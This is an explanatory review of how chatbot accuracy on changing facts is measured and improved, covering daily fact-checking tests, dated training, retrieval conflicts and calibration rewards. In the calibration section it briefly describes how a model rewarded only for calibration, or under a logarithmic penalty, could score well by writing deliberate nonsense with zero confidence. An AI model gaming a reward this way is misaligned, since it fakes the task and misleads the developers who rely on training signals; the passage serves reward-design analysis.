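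Supplying the facts can help. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the American fact-checking organization PolitiFact had rated over 18 years. Each model had to predict which of six labels, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", the fact-checkers had chosen. The models struggled, but curated evidence helped. This supports giving graders evidence instead of relying on their memory, although choosing among six labels also requires fine judgments on which two careful people might differ.

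Some published results depend heavily on a model's judgment. In May 2026, Forum AI, a company that evaluates chatbots, released a study that used its own model to grade answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok to more than 3,100 questions. According to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, while nearly 36% contained a factual error, so at least 54% failed only on bias or sources. Forum AI built the grading model with advice from specialists in foreign affairs and geopolitics, but readers still have to trust the model's standard of balance to accept that those answers were biased.

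Researchers often defend a model grader by showing that it agrees with another one, as Anthropic did in its test of political even-handedness. High agreement could mean that both models grade carefully, or that they share a view of what counts as balanced. A more direct check is to plant errors in the replies, such as naming a former minister as the current one or distorting one side's argument, and count how many the grader catches. People who know the current facts or hold the view in question have to write these errors.

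### Knowledge without a key

For implicit knowledge, a human grader may have nothing to check a model's answer against. To write an answer key for the ward's sick-leave arrangement, a researcher would have to interview the staff, who might not mention Maria because everyone there knows about her. Publishing the key would make it available as training text for the next model. *HalluLens* guards against such leaks by generating new questions from Wikipedia, but each new question about a ward needs another interview. Keeping the key secret would prevent leaks but also stop other researchers from checking it.

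Liu and colleagues' definition of hallucination excludes claims that the reference source doesn't cover, so an invented answer can be scored as having no hallucinations. In one of their examples, a model names a capital for Freedonia, a fictional country in a Marx Brothers film, and gives its population as two million. The retrieved document contradicts the capital but doesn't mention population, so only the capital counts as a hallucination. An invented rota for the ward might contain ten uncovered claims about names, times and telephone numbers and still have a hallucination rate of zero.

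Counting every undocumented claim as an error would penalize some true claims. The Open Data Institute, a British research organization, tests models on questions about public services with a benchmark called CitizenQuery-UK. It found that models became less accurate when given examples to follow, and focused on information that gov.uk, the government's website, did not support. An official website is a sensible standard for tax rules, but it is less suitable for questions about how a local office applies a rule, because an experienced adviser's correct answer might not appear on the site.

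Researchers can also plant the knowledge, as Gruenbaum and colleagues did when they hid unwritten promises in the recorded calls of a fictional company. They know the right answer, but only because they put the evidence in the files. *AbstentionBench* doesn't need a right answer because it checks whether a model declines to answer when a necessary detail is missing. This suits the ward example well, provided the test also includes answerable questions, since otherwise a model that declined every question would get a perfect score.

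### Full Fact's daily test

People with up-to-date knowledge can catch errors that a fixed key or a model grader would miss. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, reports a test of this kind by a British fact-checking charity. For ten weeks, its staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed public issues such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Staff annotated replies by hand against their own benchmark answers, using five criteria:

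- **Factuality:** the claims are accurate and represent the evidence correctly.
- **Transparency:** the reply cites good sources, communicates uncertainty and separates fact from opinion.
- **Timeliness:** the information is current, and the model recognizes when its knowledge may be stale.
- **Consistency:** the answer stays materially the same over time and across different wordings.
- **Civic responsibility:** the reply is balanced on questions that matter to democracy and does not spread misinformation.

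Many of the chatbots' answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central false claims behind the more sensitive questions. But the chatbots sometimes presented old information as current or missed policy changes. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, an article from a Turkish news channel, names the five chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok and gives examples of these errors. On 15 September, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July. Several chatbots gave £8.86 as the weekly payment to asylum seekers, although the rate had risen to £9.95 in June 2025. Gemini and Claude sometimes stated the old figure outright.

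One error would have been hard for an automatic grader to explain. On 4 August, Gemini was asked how many migrants had arrived by small boat in the first half of 2026, and it answered 12,210. The fact-checkers worked out that it had taken the total reported as of 1 August, 14,526, and subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July. The subtraction is correct, but the result still includes arrivals on 1 August. Gemini had calculated a new figure from true ones and presented it as the answer, whereas most other replies gave the right number.

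Asking the same question every day also reveals errors that come and go. Several chatbots were asked when England last won a major football trophy. On some days they correctly said 2025, when England won the women's European Championship, and on others they said 2022. If a chatbot is wrong on three days out of ten, a single test has a 70% chance of missing the error, while ten independent daily tests have less than a 3% chance of missing it.

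Inconsistent answers are a useful warning sign when the fact stays the same during the test, but they can mislead when the fact changes. A chatbot that switched from Starmer to Burnham on the right day would look less consistent than one that named Starmer every day from June to September. A program that only compared each reply with the previous day's could not tell a correction from a new error. Full Fact's graders can, because they also score timeliness.

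The chatbots also struggled with rules that differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Several gave one broad answer, as if a rule from one nation seemed to apply across the UK. The score for such a reply depends on the test. Suppose a chatbot always gives the English rule, and the other three nations each have a different one. Its answer would score about 84% on a test that weights the nations by population, and 25% on a test that weights them equally. It would score zero if the test requires a statement that the rule varies, as Full Fact expects. This last standard is the most useful to someone in Cardiff, who can't tell from a single confident answer that the rule applies only in England.

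Twenty-two questions are too few to estimate how often chatbots are wrong in general. Asking them daily for 70 days could produce 1,540 answers from each chatbot, but repeated answers to one question tend to be right or wrong together. If $m$ is the number of repeats and $\rho$ is the correlation between them, then $n$ questions are worth about

$$\frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent answers. With a correlation of 0.5, which is only an assumption, the 1,540 answers are worth about 43. For a chatbot with an error rate of 20%, the margin of error would then be about 12 percentage points, compared with 2 if every answer were independent. A gap of five points between two chatbots would mean little.

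Full Fact also chose the questions, and that choice can affect the results as much as the chatbots do. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* mentions a trial earlier in 2026 in which models made dozens of major errors when assessing false claims. That trial focused on misinformation, so it doesn't contradict the better results on everyday questions. The benchmark covers British public life, and its human graders still have to decide what counts as balance on a question like asylum support. Full Fact has promised to publish its results in full, which would at least let others challenge individual decisions.

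Other organizations have also found outdated answers. In a study by 22 media organizations, including the German broadcaster DW, an assistant named Olaf Scholz as chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz had taken office. Which?, a British consumer group, found two assistants quoting capital gains tax rates that had not applied since October 2024. These tests confirm that ordinary users get outdated answers, but testers can't determine the cause from a wrong reply alone. The chatbot may have relied on its weights, searched and found an old page, or found the right page and failed to use it. To distinguish these causes, testers would have to record whether the chatbot searched for each reply and which documents the search returned.

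## Grounding answers in time: dates, search and updated training

An answer can become outdated at several points between the question and the reply, and developers need a different remedy for each.

### Six steps to a dated answer

Suppose that in October 2026 a tenant asks how much notice a landlord has to give before raising the rent, and this time names the region, where the notice period rose from one month to three in January. A chatbot whose training text ended last year has to get through six steps:

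1. Know today's date. The software usually supplies it in the instructions before the conversation. As van Adrichem and colleagues found, this nearly always changes the year a model states but hardly ever changes the year implied by its verb tenses, so the date may have less influence on the answer than it seems to.
2. Recognize that the answer may have changed. Words like "latest" are a clue, but the tenant's question contains none, so the model has to go by the subject. If it treats the rule as fixed, it answers from its weights and never searches. Its own uncertainty is a poor trigger, since outdated answers often come with high confidence.
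3. Search. The model writes a query, and software ranks pages by how well they match. That software often includes a language model with a cutoff of its own. A question about countries hit by the 2020 hurricane season might not match a page about the damage Iota did in Nicaragua, if the model's training ended before Iota was the name of a hurricane.
4. Date the sources. Software can pass on the date when a page first appeared or last changed. But a page that changed yesterday may contain only a corrected spelling, and an article from today may describe the rules of 2019.
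5. Resolve conflicts. If old guides give one month and an official notice gives three, the model has to work out that the rule changed, not that experts disagree about it.
6. State the date to which the answer applies. "Three months, under the rule in force since January 2026" tells the tenant what to check. This date has to come from the source. If the model writes "as of October 2026" before a figure from a 2024 guide, the old answer looks freshly checked.

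If each step independently succeeded 95% of the time, all six would succeed only 74% of the time. Some failures do no harm. For example, a model that skips the search is still right when nothing has changed. Changes to training mainly help with the first two steps and with what the model can say without searching, so retrieval has to handle the rest.

### Training on dated text

The hurricane example comes from *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021), in which Dhingra, Cole and colleagues tried the most direct remedy for undated training text, adding the dates. They put a prefix such as "year: 2014" before each passage of news from 2010 to 2018 and trained T5, a Google model with about 740 million parameters, to fill in missing names and dates.

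The earlier example of the finance minister shows why this should work. Without dates, nine years of reports about the former minister outweigh one year of reports about the successor. With a date prefix, all the passages labeled with the tenth year name the successor, so the model fits them best by always giving the successor's name for that year.

Dhingra and colleagues compared the dated model with one trained on the same text without dates, and with nine models each trained on text from a single year. They tested every model on sentences such as "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for ___", where the right answer depends on the year. They scored the answers with F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives partial credit when an answer shares words with the correct one.

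| Training text | Facts from 2010–2018 | Facts from 2019–2020, after training |
|---|---|---|
| Without dates | 28.1 | 19.8 |
| One model per year | 28.5 | 21.8 |
| With a date prefix | 29.6 | 22.2 |

The gains are small, but individual errors fit the explanation. The undated model named Janet Yellen when asked who chaired the US Federal Reserve in 2019, while the dated model correctly named Jerome Powell. Dates helped larger models more, adding 2.1 points to the largest version of T5, which has 11 billion parameters, and making no useful difference to the smallest.

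No model could predict changes that happened after its training. The dated model did better on 2019 and 2020 because it carried forward answers that were still true. It was also better at identifying which answers might change, which the second step requires. When the researchers moved the year in the prefix from 2019 toward 2029, its confidence dropped faster for facts that had several answers between 2010 and 2020 than for facts that had only one. On a small set of 86 questions about the future, which the researchers wrote themselves, it was more uncertain about where an annual sports event would take place than about where a landmark would be.

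Adding dates means finding one for every document, and a publication date only approximates the period a text describes. But it still adds a lot of information. Only about 4% of the sentences in the news collection mentioned a year between 2010 and 2018, so the prefix gave the other 96% a rough date.

*TiMoE* (2025) builds dates into the model's structure by combining several smaller models, each trained on text from a different period, and switching off those trained on text from after the question's date. It scored about 3% higher than other models of similar size, including versions of Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, which received the date only in the prompt. It was especially good at avoiding outdated answers. For a question about today, it can use all of its smaller models, but its knowledge still ends with its newest training text.

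### Aligning a finished model to a year

Retraining a large model with dates is expensive, so other researchers have tried to get more recent answers out of existing models. In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) collected 20,148 questions from Wikipedia tables, each with at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023. They tested Llama 2 70B, whose training text ended in September 2022. The model's F1 score was 55.9 when they accepted any answer that had been correct at some time since 2000, but only 17.2 when they accepted only the answers for 2022. Among single years, it scored highest against the answers for 2019.

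They then tried three ways of aligning it to 2022:

- **Prompting.** They added the words "as of year 2022, the answer is" to each question and showed the model five sample questions with 2022 answers.
- **Fine-tuning to a year.** They trained the model further on 5,000 questions with their 2022 answers, without mentioning any date. They chose questions that the model already answered correctly some of the time, because training on unfamiliar answers might teach it to invent them.
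- **Adaptive fine-tuning.** They trained the model to give the latest answer it seemed to know for each question, preceded by the year that answer came from.

| Method | Score against 2022 answers | Score against answers from any year since 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| No alignment | 17.2 | 55.9 |
| Prompting | 27.4 | 54.1 |
| Fine-tuning to 2022 | 27.9 | 55.4 |
| Adaptive fine-tuning | 25.7 | 57.9 |

Fine-tuning the model to answer as of 2022 raised its score against that year's answers by 62%, which suggests that it had stored many newer answers it didn't normally give. To check that the model had not simply learned the test's format, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned it on questions from the same collection but with answers from random years. Its answers did not become more recent. The test questions most similar to the training questions also improved no more than the rest, so the model was probably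 not copying facts from the fine-tuning data.

The side effects were small, with the score for answers from any year dropping by 0.5 points. A bigger limitation is that a model tuned to treat 2022 as the present will presumably still do so in 2026 unless developers tune it again. Adaptive fine-tuning scores slightly lower on 2022 answers but comes closest to the last of the six steps, because the reader sees the year. Even with the best method, the model scored only about half as high on 2022 answers as it did when any past answer counted.

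Later methods adjust the model's internal activations while it answers, without changing its weights. *Temporal Alignment of Time Sensitive Facts with Activation Engineering* (2025) runs a phrase such as "The year is 2010" through the model, records the activations at a chosen layer and adds them to the activations for the question. *TARDIS* (2025) makes a similar adjustment without needing labeled examples from the target period, and reports accuracy gains of up to 19.2%. These methods take little compute and are easy to undo, but like prompting and fine-tuning to a year, they can only draw on knowledge already in the weights.

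### Adding newer text

Developers can give the weights new information by resuming pretraining on newer text, which is called continued pretraining. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works by training a three-billion-parameter model on 114 successive releases of the Common Crawl web archive, from May 2013 to July 2024. For comparison, they trained seven models from scratch with cutoff dates about two years apart, each on all the text available up to its cutoff.

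The seven separate models were trained on 1.16 trillion tokens in total and the continued run on 440 billion, so continued pretraining needed 2.6 times less computation. With the best settings, it predicted web text from across the period almost as well as the separate models did. Li and colleagues mainly measured how well the models predicted text, so the result doesn't show how often a chatbot updated this way would name the right minister.

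The main side effect is forgetting, and models trained only on each new release became much worse at predicting older text. The standard remedy is replay, which mixes old text into the new. Li and colleagues got good results by taking half of each month's training text from earlier months. Giving every past month an equal share worked less well, because by the hundredth month the new text made up only 1% of the mixture.

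Replay helps with stable facts but can work against changing ones. Suppose all the new text names the new finance minister, all the replayed text names the old one, and both mention the office equally often. If half the mixture is replay, a model that fits it will name each minister half the time. If 10% is replay, it will name the new minister 90% of the time. That small share may be enough to preserve other knowledge, since *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) found that models kept a substantial amount of their earlier knowledge with only 10% replay. In the tests by Li and colleagues, replay improved results on mathematics and the documentation of NumPy, a stable programming library. It worsened results on questions from Stack Overflow, a programming forum, and the documentation of PyTorch, both of which change quickly.

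Newer ways of choosing the replayed text could make this problem worse. *When to Review* (2026) adapts spaced repetition from human study, replaying old examples sooner if the model has become worse at predicting them and later if it still predicts them well. As the model learns the new minister's name, an undated sentence with the old name becomes harder to predict, so the schedule would bring it back sooner. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that text the model generates can replace the original training text for replay, but a model with outdated information would generate sentences saying the old minister is still in office. Both concerns are inferences from how the methods work and need testing. Filtering out sentences about changed facts might avoid both problems.

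Adding dates to training text also helps, because a sentence about the old minister does no harm if the model links it to the right year. When Dhingra and colleagues updated their models with text from 2019, the undated model got worse on earlier years at every mixture of old and new text. The dated model lost very little as long as new text made up no more than 60% of the mixture. With an even mixture, it needed only 10,000 further training steps to match a model retrained from scratch for 300,000.

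### Editing individual facts

Developers can also change one fact at a time through knowledge editing, which alters a small part of the model's weights so that it completes a particular statement differently, for instance with the new minister's name. This needs little computation and no new training text, but somebody has to supply each correction. If a model held a million changing facts and a tenth of them changed each year, its developer would have to find and check about 270 corrections a day. Continued pretraining doesn't require a list of corrections, but as Dhingra and colleagues point out, the model then has to learn which facts have changed and which have not.

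A change in one fact also affects others. The new minister may belong to a different party and may have left a post that someone else now holds. An edit that changes only the answer to "Who is the finance minister?" would leave the model's answers inconsistent.

Van Adrichem and colleagues edited eight models to change the year implied by verb tense. The implied year moved to within six years of the target, but the year the models gave when asked hardly changed. Edits of ordinary facts may spread better than edits of something as pervasive as the current year. Still, a developer who tested only the edited sentence would have missed this, so a fair test must also check related statements and unrelated ones that should have stayed the same.

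### When old and new pages compete

Retrieval avoids these problems with the weights, but old and new text still compete in the search results. In the tenant's case, there are a dozen old guides and one official notice. If all thirteen match the question equally well and the software passes five of them to the model, the notice has only a 38% chance of being included, and if it is, the model also receives four old guides.

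Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *HoH*, measured this competition. They compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from June to November 2024 and had language models write questions about facts that had changed, with both the current and the outdated answer. They also built a search engine that held both old and new versions of the articles. These figures show how often at least one page of each kind appeared in the top five results:

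| Ranking | Current page | Outdated page |
|---|---|---|
| By relevance only | 87% | 88% |
| With newer pages favored | 70% | 50% |

Favoring newer pages removed many outdated ones but also lost some that the model needed. The ranking used a bell-shaped curve to discount older pages. If the curve had a standard deviation of one year, a page would keep 61% of its score after one year, 14% after two and 1% after three. That might suit a question about the newest phone. But if the only authoritative page on an official rule were five years old, it would almost vanish from the results, even if the rule hadn't changed.

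Ouyang and colleagues then tested what happens when a model receives both kinds of page. Each prompt contained today's date and the date on which each passage last changed, and it told the model to prefer current information. All the models in this comparison received one passage with the current answer and two irrelevant ones. Adding a single outdated passage had these effects:

| Model | Correct without it | Correct with it | Wrong without it | Wrong with it |
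|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93% | 81% | 4% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 69% | 5% | 19% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77% | 54% | 4% | 20% |

In the remaining cases, the model expressed uncertainty. Adding irrelevant passages did little damage, so the harm came from the content of the outdated passage, not the prompt's length. The models often gave confident wrong answers when the search found only outdated passages, but were more likely to admit that they didn't know when it found neither the current nor the outdated answer.

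The order of the passages also mattered, but the better order differed between models. With one current and one outdated passage, Llama 3.1 70B was right 90% of the time if the newer passage came first and 75% if it came last. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the figures were 42% and 70%, so a developer can't fix the problem by choosing one order for all models.

These open models date from 2024, and current ones may do better. Each outdated passage was an earlier version of the same article and looked almost identical to the current one, which made the test harder than an ordinary search. However, every passage had a reliable date, which made it easier.

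The model's parametric knowledge also affects which page it follows. If a fact changed after the training text ended, the weights can support only the outdated page. If the fact changed earlier, the weights may hold the new answer, but *When Benchmarks Age* found that an outdated passage often made models revert to the old one. Conversely, a model that relies too heavily on its weights may treat an accurate new page as a mistake, which is one way a chatbot could search the news and still deny a recent event.

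### Telling a changed fact from a disagreement

Always trusting the newest page would give the tenant the right answer, but it would be a mistake when the question is whether rent control reduces the supply of housing, because the latest study isn't necessarily the best one. A model therefore has to identify the kind of conflict between sources before it can resolve it.

Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into Conflicts*, tested whether models can do this. They collected 458 questions, ran most of them through Google Search and had trained annotators read the results. The annotators classified the relationship between the sources, and the researchers specified how a good reply should handle each kind. Another language model then graded the replies, agreeing with people on 89% of a sample. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched on:

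| Relationship between sources | Questions | A good reply | Good replies, ordinary prompt | Good replies, conflict classified first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | Answers plainly | 78% | 75% |
| Different but compatible answers | 115 | Combines them | 83% | 83% |
| Outdated or false source | 67 | Gives the current, reliable answer | 74% | 76% |
| Conflicting opinions or findings | 115 | Describes the debate neutrally | 36% | 73% |

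Questions on which sources disagree were by far the hardest for models. The models often reported a single view, or mentioned several but clearly favored one. Some replies made the opposite mistake, hedging or listing several possibilities when nothing was in dispute or the answer had changed. One reply about how many people had visited the International Space Station gave 258 and "over 260" as if the sources disagreed, although the first figure was old. A better reply gave 279 as of March 2024 and described the lower numbers as earlier counts.

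Accuracy scores would miss much of this. Across the models tested, 87% to 92% of replies to questions with a single answer contained that answer, but only 59% to 68% of all replies handled the sources properly. When Cattan and colleagues told the models which kind of conflict they faced, the share of good replies rose by an average of 24 percentage points. The models can therefore usually write a suitable reply when told the kind of conflict. Identifying it themselves is harder, and the best model classified only 65% of the questions correctly.

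The annotators found only five cases of misinformation among the 458 questions, so the study provides little evidence about deliberate falsehoods. The researchers also chose questions likely to produce conflicting results, so the shares in the table don't show how common each kind of conflict is in everyday searches.

### Tests of chatbots that can search

Controlled experiments show where search can fail, but they don't measure how well commercial chatbots search the live web. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in March 2025, describes a large early test by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism. Its researchers took ten articles from each of 20 news publishers and gave an excerpt from each article to eight search tools, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Grok. The tools had to identify the article's headline, publisher, publication date and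 web address, for a total of 1,600 queries. The researchers used only excerpts that brought up the original article in the first three results of an ordinary Google search.

When the chatbots couldn't answer accurately, they generally gave wrong or speculative answers instead of declining. Paid versions gave confidently wrong answers more often than free ones. Several tools invented links or cited copies of an article on other sites. Copies matter for changing facts because a republished article may carry a later date than the original and make old information look new. The test measured how well the tools identified sources, not how well they answered questions about the news, and the tools have since changed a great deal.

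Two tests from August 2026 give different impressions of newer chatbots. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. They wrote questions based on false narratives spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and repeated them uncritically less often than search engines did. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse.

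The charity Full Fact (2026) reported less positive results when it asked several models about fake content and false claims circulating online, including AI-generated images, wars and supposed royal quarrels. Multiple models repeated misinformation both before and after Full Fact published articles correcting it. Before publication, there may have been no correction for a search to find. Afterwards there was at least one, so models that still repeated the misinformation either didn't search, didn't find the correction or didn't use it.

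The two results are compatible. NPR and NewsGuard used narratives linked to particular governments. Journalists and researchers follow these narratives closely, so accurate accounts were probably easy to find. By contrast, a fake image that appeared yesterday may be shared thousands of times before anybody checks it. Both tests also concern false claims, and outdated claims are a different problem. An old article about a former minister may come from a reliable site, so filtering out unreliable sites would not remove it.

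Outdated answers turned up in Full Fact's daily questions and in the study by 22 media organizations. A small test from autumn 2026 suggests which questions are most at risk. For Tom's Guide's *Think your AI chatbot is up to date?*, a journalist asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini five questions about recent events and products:

| Question | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who won the World Cup in 2026? | Right | Right | Right |
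| What major feature did Apple add to Siri in iOS 27? | Right | Right | Right |
| What is the newest iPhone? | Right | Wrong | Right |
| What is the newest flagship Claude model? | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Does Google Home work with other companies' AI? | Right | Wrong | Right |

The first two questions name a year or a version, so their answers won't change and older pages don't contradict them. All six replies were right. The other three ask about the present without a date, so older pages can give answers that were once correct, and only five of nine replies were right. Claude correctly described a new feature of iOS 27 but wrongly named the iPhone 17 as the newest model, although search was switched on. Tom's Guide suggests that a chatbot has to recognize that it needs to search, which would explain the difference if the undated iPhone question looked like one the model could already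 answer.

Five questions are far too few to rank the chatbots, and the Claude version in the test was not the latest. Still, the pattern matches the experiments on changing facts and suggests that it helps to include a date in the question, as in "Which iPhone did Apple release in September 2026?" Both the model and the search engine can then use the date. This helps only if the user already suspects that the answer has changed.

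### Why search helps some questions more than others

Search works best when somebody has written down the answer, reliable pages agree, and something distinguishes the new answer from the old one. The winner of the 2026 World Cup meets all three conditions. A change of finance minister usually meets them within hours, because news outlets publish dated reports of it everywhere. A small change to a local rent rule meets them less well, because one official page may be the only source and old guides may rank above it in search results for years.

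Contested questions fail the second condition, because reliable pages disagree and a better search finds more of the disagreement. Selecting only a few pages can also distort the debate. Suppose 55% of the relevant pages take one side on rent control and the software passes five of them, picked at random, to the model. The chance that at least four of the five take the same side is 39%, which would make a nearly even debate look lopsided. Real rankings aren't random, and if they favor popular pages, the imbalance could be the same in every search. Retrieving more pages would help, but the model would still have to describe the debate fairly. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so for only about a third of such questions unless it classified the conflict first.

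Search also lets a model support a one-sided answer with links. Even if the sources are real and the quotations accurate, the reader may get a false idea of what experts think. Checking each claim against its source wouldn't reveal what the answer left out.

Unwritten knowledge fails the first condition. If no page describes how the ward replaces a nurse who calls in sick, a search will return the procedures of other hospitals. In the tests by Ouyang and colleagues, a relevant-looking page with the wrong answer did more harm than finding nothing, and another hospital's procedure could have the same effect. A model that might otherwise have admitted it didn't know the ward's arrangement can instead write a confident answer that cites official documents. Those citations would give an agency nurse on a first shift even less reason to doubt it.

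## Expressing uncertainty, reporting disagreement and asking for context

A chatbot can't find out by searching where a tenant lives, which side of the rent-control debate is right, or how one ward covers for a sick nurse. It can still avoid hallucinating by warning the reader about the specific problem. Developers can train a model to show how sure it is, which helps most with obscure stable facts. For other questions, the model needs to explain why the answer is uncertain or ask for a missing detail.

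### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

Faithful uncertainty means that a reply sounds as sure as the model is. To measure it, Yona and colleagues compare two numbers for each claim. The first is the model's internal confidence in a claim $A$, estimated by asking the same question $k$ times:

$$\text{conf}(A) = 1 - \frac{\text{number of answers that contradict } A}{k}$$

The second is decisiveness, $\text{dec}(A)$, the probability a reader would give to the claim based only on the reply's wording. Another language model usually estimates this probability. The faithfulness of the reply is 1 minus the average gap between the two numbers.

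Suppose a model gives 14 May as somebody's birthday in three of ten attempts and other dates in the rest, so its internal confidence in 14 May is 0.3. If it writes "Her birthday is 14 May" and readers would give that sentence a 95% chance of being true, the reply scores 0.35. The reply "It might be 14 May, but I'm mostly guessing" could have a decisiveness of about 0.3 and would then get a perfect score, whether or not the date is right.

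Yona and colleagues give every level of internal confidence equal weight when they compare models, because otherwise a model with high confidence in nearly every answer could score well by always sounding certain. They report that leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7, and they treat 0.5 as the score of a model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence. A model that always sounds certain would score 0.5, but by the same formula one that always sounds half sure would average 0.75, so even a score of 0.7 doesn't show that the wording follows the confidence.

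A model's internal confidence can also guide when it searches. A model that has high confidence in the symbol for gold can answer at once, while one that gives a different birthday each time should look it up. Yona and colleagues argue that if a model isn't aware of its own confidence, separate software has to decide when to search, using rough rules about types of question. They also want a model to express doubt when a page contradicts something it had high confidence in.

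### Sounding sure about an outdated fact

Both uses of confidence fail when a model is consistently wrong, for example when it gives the former finance minister's name with an internal confidence of 0.9. If the model searches only when its confidence is below 0.8, it won't search. If it finds the new minister's name anyway, its confidence in the old name counts against the accurate page.

Rewarding faithfulness, the match between how decisive a reply sounds and the model's internal confidence, could remove a useful warning. Suppose the model has a confidence of 0.9 in the wrong name for a minister. It writes "I think the minister is X, but this may have changed", and a reader would give the claim a 60% chance of being true. The reply's decisiveness is then 0.6, which is 0.3 below the model's confidence, so it scores 0.7. "The minister is X", with a decisiveness of 0.95, differs from the model's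 confidence by only 0.05, so it scores 0.95 despite omitting the warning.

Yona and colleagues suggest that tests of search agents should penalize a model for relying on a source that conflicts with its stored knowledge. That is sensible when the stored knowledge is current, but if the fact has changed, the test would penalize the correct answer. A model therefore needs another reason to search, based on the subject of the question rather than the model's confidence. The probes that Elbadry and colleagues trained to detect changed facts might provide one.

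### Rewarding accurate confidence

Developers can also train a model to state confidence that matches how often it is right. The usual form of reinforcement learning for reasoning gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as knowledge. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence $q$ after each answer and subtracted the Brier score as a penalty:

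$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

Here $z$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. With full confidence, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1. A wrong answer given with 50% confidence loses only 0.25.

If an answer has a probability $p$ of being correct, its average reward simplifies to

$$p^2 - (p-q)^2$$

For any given answer, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating its true chance of being correct, $q = p$. The expected reward is then $p^2$, which is highest for the answer most likely to be correct. A model that is right 60% of the time averages 0.36 points if it states 60% confidence, compared with 0.20 if it always states 100%.

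The correctness term matters because a model rewarded only for calibration could write nonsense, state zero confidence and receive a perfect score. Replacing the Brier score with a logarithmic penalty could also make nonsense score higher than a real attempt. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would average $0.5 - \ln 2 = -0.19$, while deliberate nonsense with zero confidence would score 0.

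Damani and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using 20,000 questions from HotpotQA that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of the needed paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often lacked the evidence. They then tested it on HotpotQA and on six other sets of questions. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers:

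| Reward | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | Other tests: accuracy | Other tests: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The first model's calibration errors equal its error rates, as they would if it always claimed to be certain. AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. On HotpotQA, the first model's AUROC was 0.50, the same as chance, and the Brier penalty raised it to 0.69. Telling the first model to analyze its uncertainty, without further training, reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

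The gain is large on familiar questions but smaller on others. Damani and colleagues note that the trained model may still give high confidence to several contradictory answers. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) applied the same reward to a small Llama model and measured a calibration error of 0.10 on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. On MedXpertQA, a harder set, the model answered only 13% correctly and its calibration error was 0.54.

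The reward requires a known correct answer, which for changing facts may be out of date. If the answer key is as old as the model's training text, the reward trains the model to be certain about outdated names. If the key is current but 30% of the posts in it have changed hands since the training text ended, a model that always names the earlier holder averages 0.40 points when it states 100% confidence and 0.49 when it states 70%. The model could therefore learn to be less sure about posts that often change hands, even if it gave the same name every time. This is an advantage over rewarding faithfulness alone, though the published experiments do not appear to have been designed to test it.

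To grade answers about whether rent control is fair, a developer would have to mark one side as correct in the answer key, and training would then make the model more confident in that side.

### Training a model to list several answers

Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, extended the reward to a model that gives several different answers, with a confidence for each. The model earns a point for each answer that appears on a list of valid answers, minus the average Brier penalty. In one example, it suggests tuberculosis (40%), pneumonia (30%) and bronchitis (30%) for a feverish, underweight patient who is coughing up blood.

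In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 25,000 descriptions of patients, each with a list of plausible diagnoses, and asked it for three diagnoses per patient. The version without confidence scores reached 0.79 on the measure of correct diagnoses per set, compared with 0.62 for three replies sampled from a model trained to give one answer. It also used 43% fewer tokens. However, its first diagnosis was correct 42% of the time, compared with 50% for the single-answer model, so a reader who looked only at the first diagnosis would be worse off.

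This approach suits contested questions better because the model doesn't have to choose one answer. But someone still has to list the valid answers. A list of diagnoses can come from medical data, but any list of legitimate views on rent control could be disputed. A confidence score also means little for a value judgment. A score of 55% for "rent control is fair" doesn't show whether 55% of people think so or whether the model assigns a 55% probability to some fact about fairness.

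### Training with metacognitive feedback

Metacognition is the ability to monitor and regulate one's own thinking. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, use it in training by also rewarding a model for judging its own performance well. The method works in these steps:

1. The model writes several replies to the same question, with a confidence score after each sentence.
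2. Software estimates the model's internal confidence in each sentence from how consistently the model gives the same claim.
3. It calculates $F$, the share of sentences whose stated confidence is close enough to the internal confidence.
4. The model predicts that share, and the software scores the prediction as $Z = 1 - (F_{\text{predicted}} - F)^2$.
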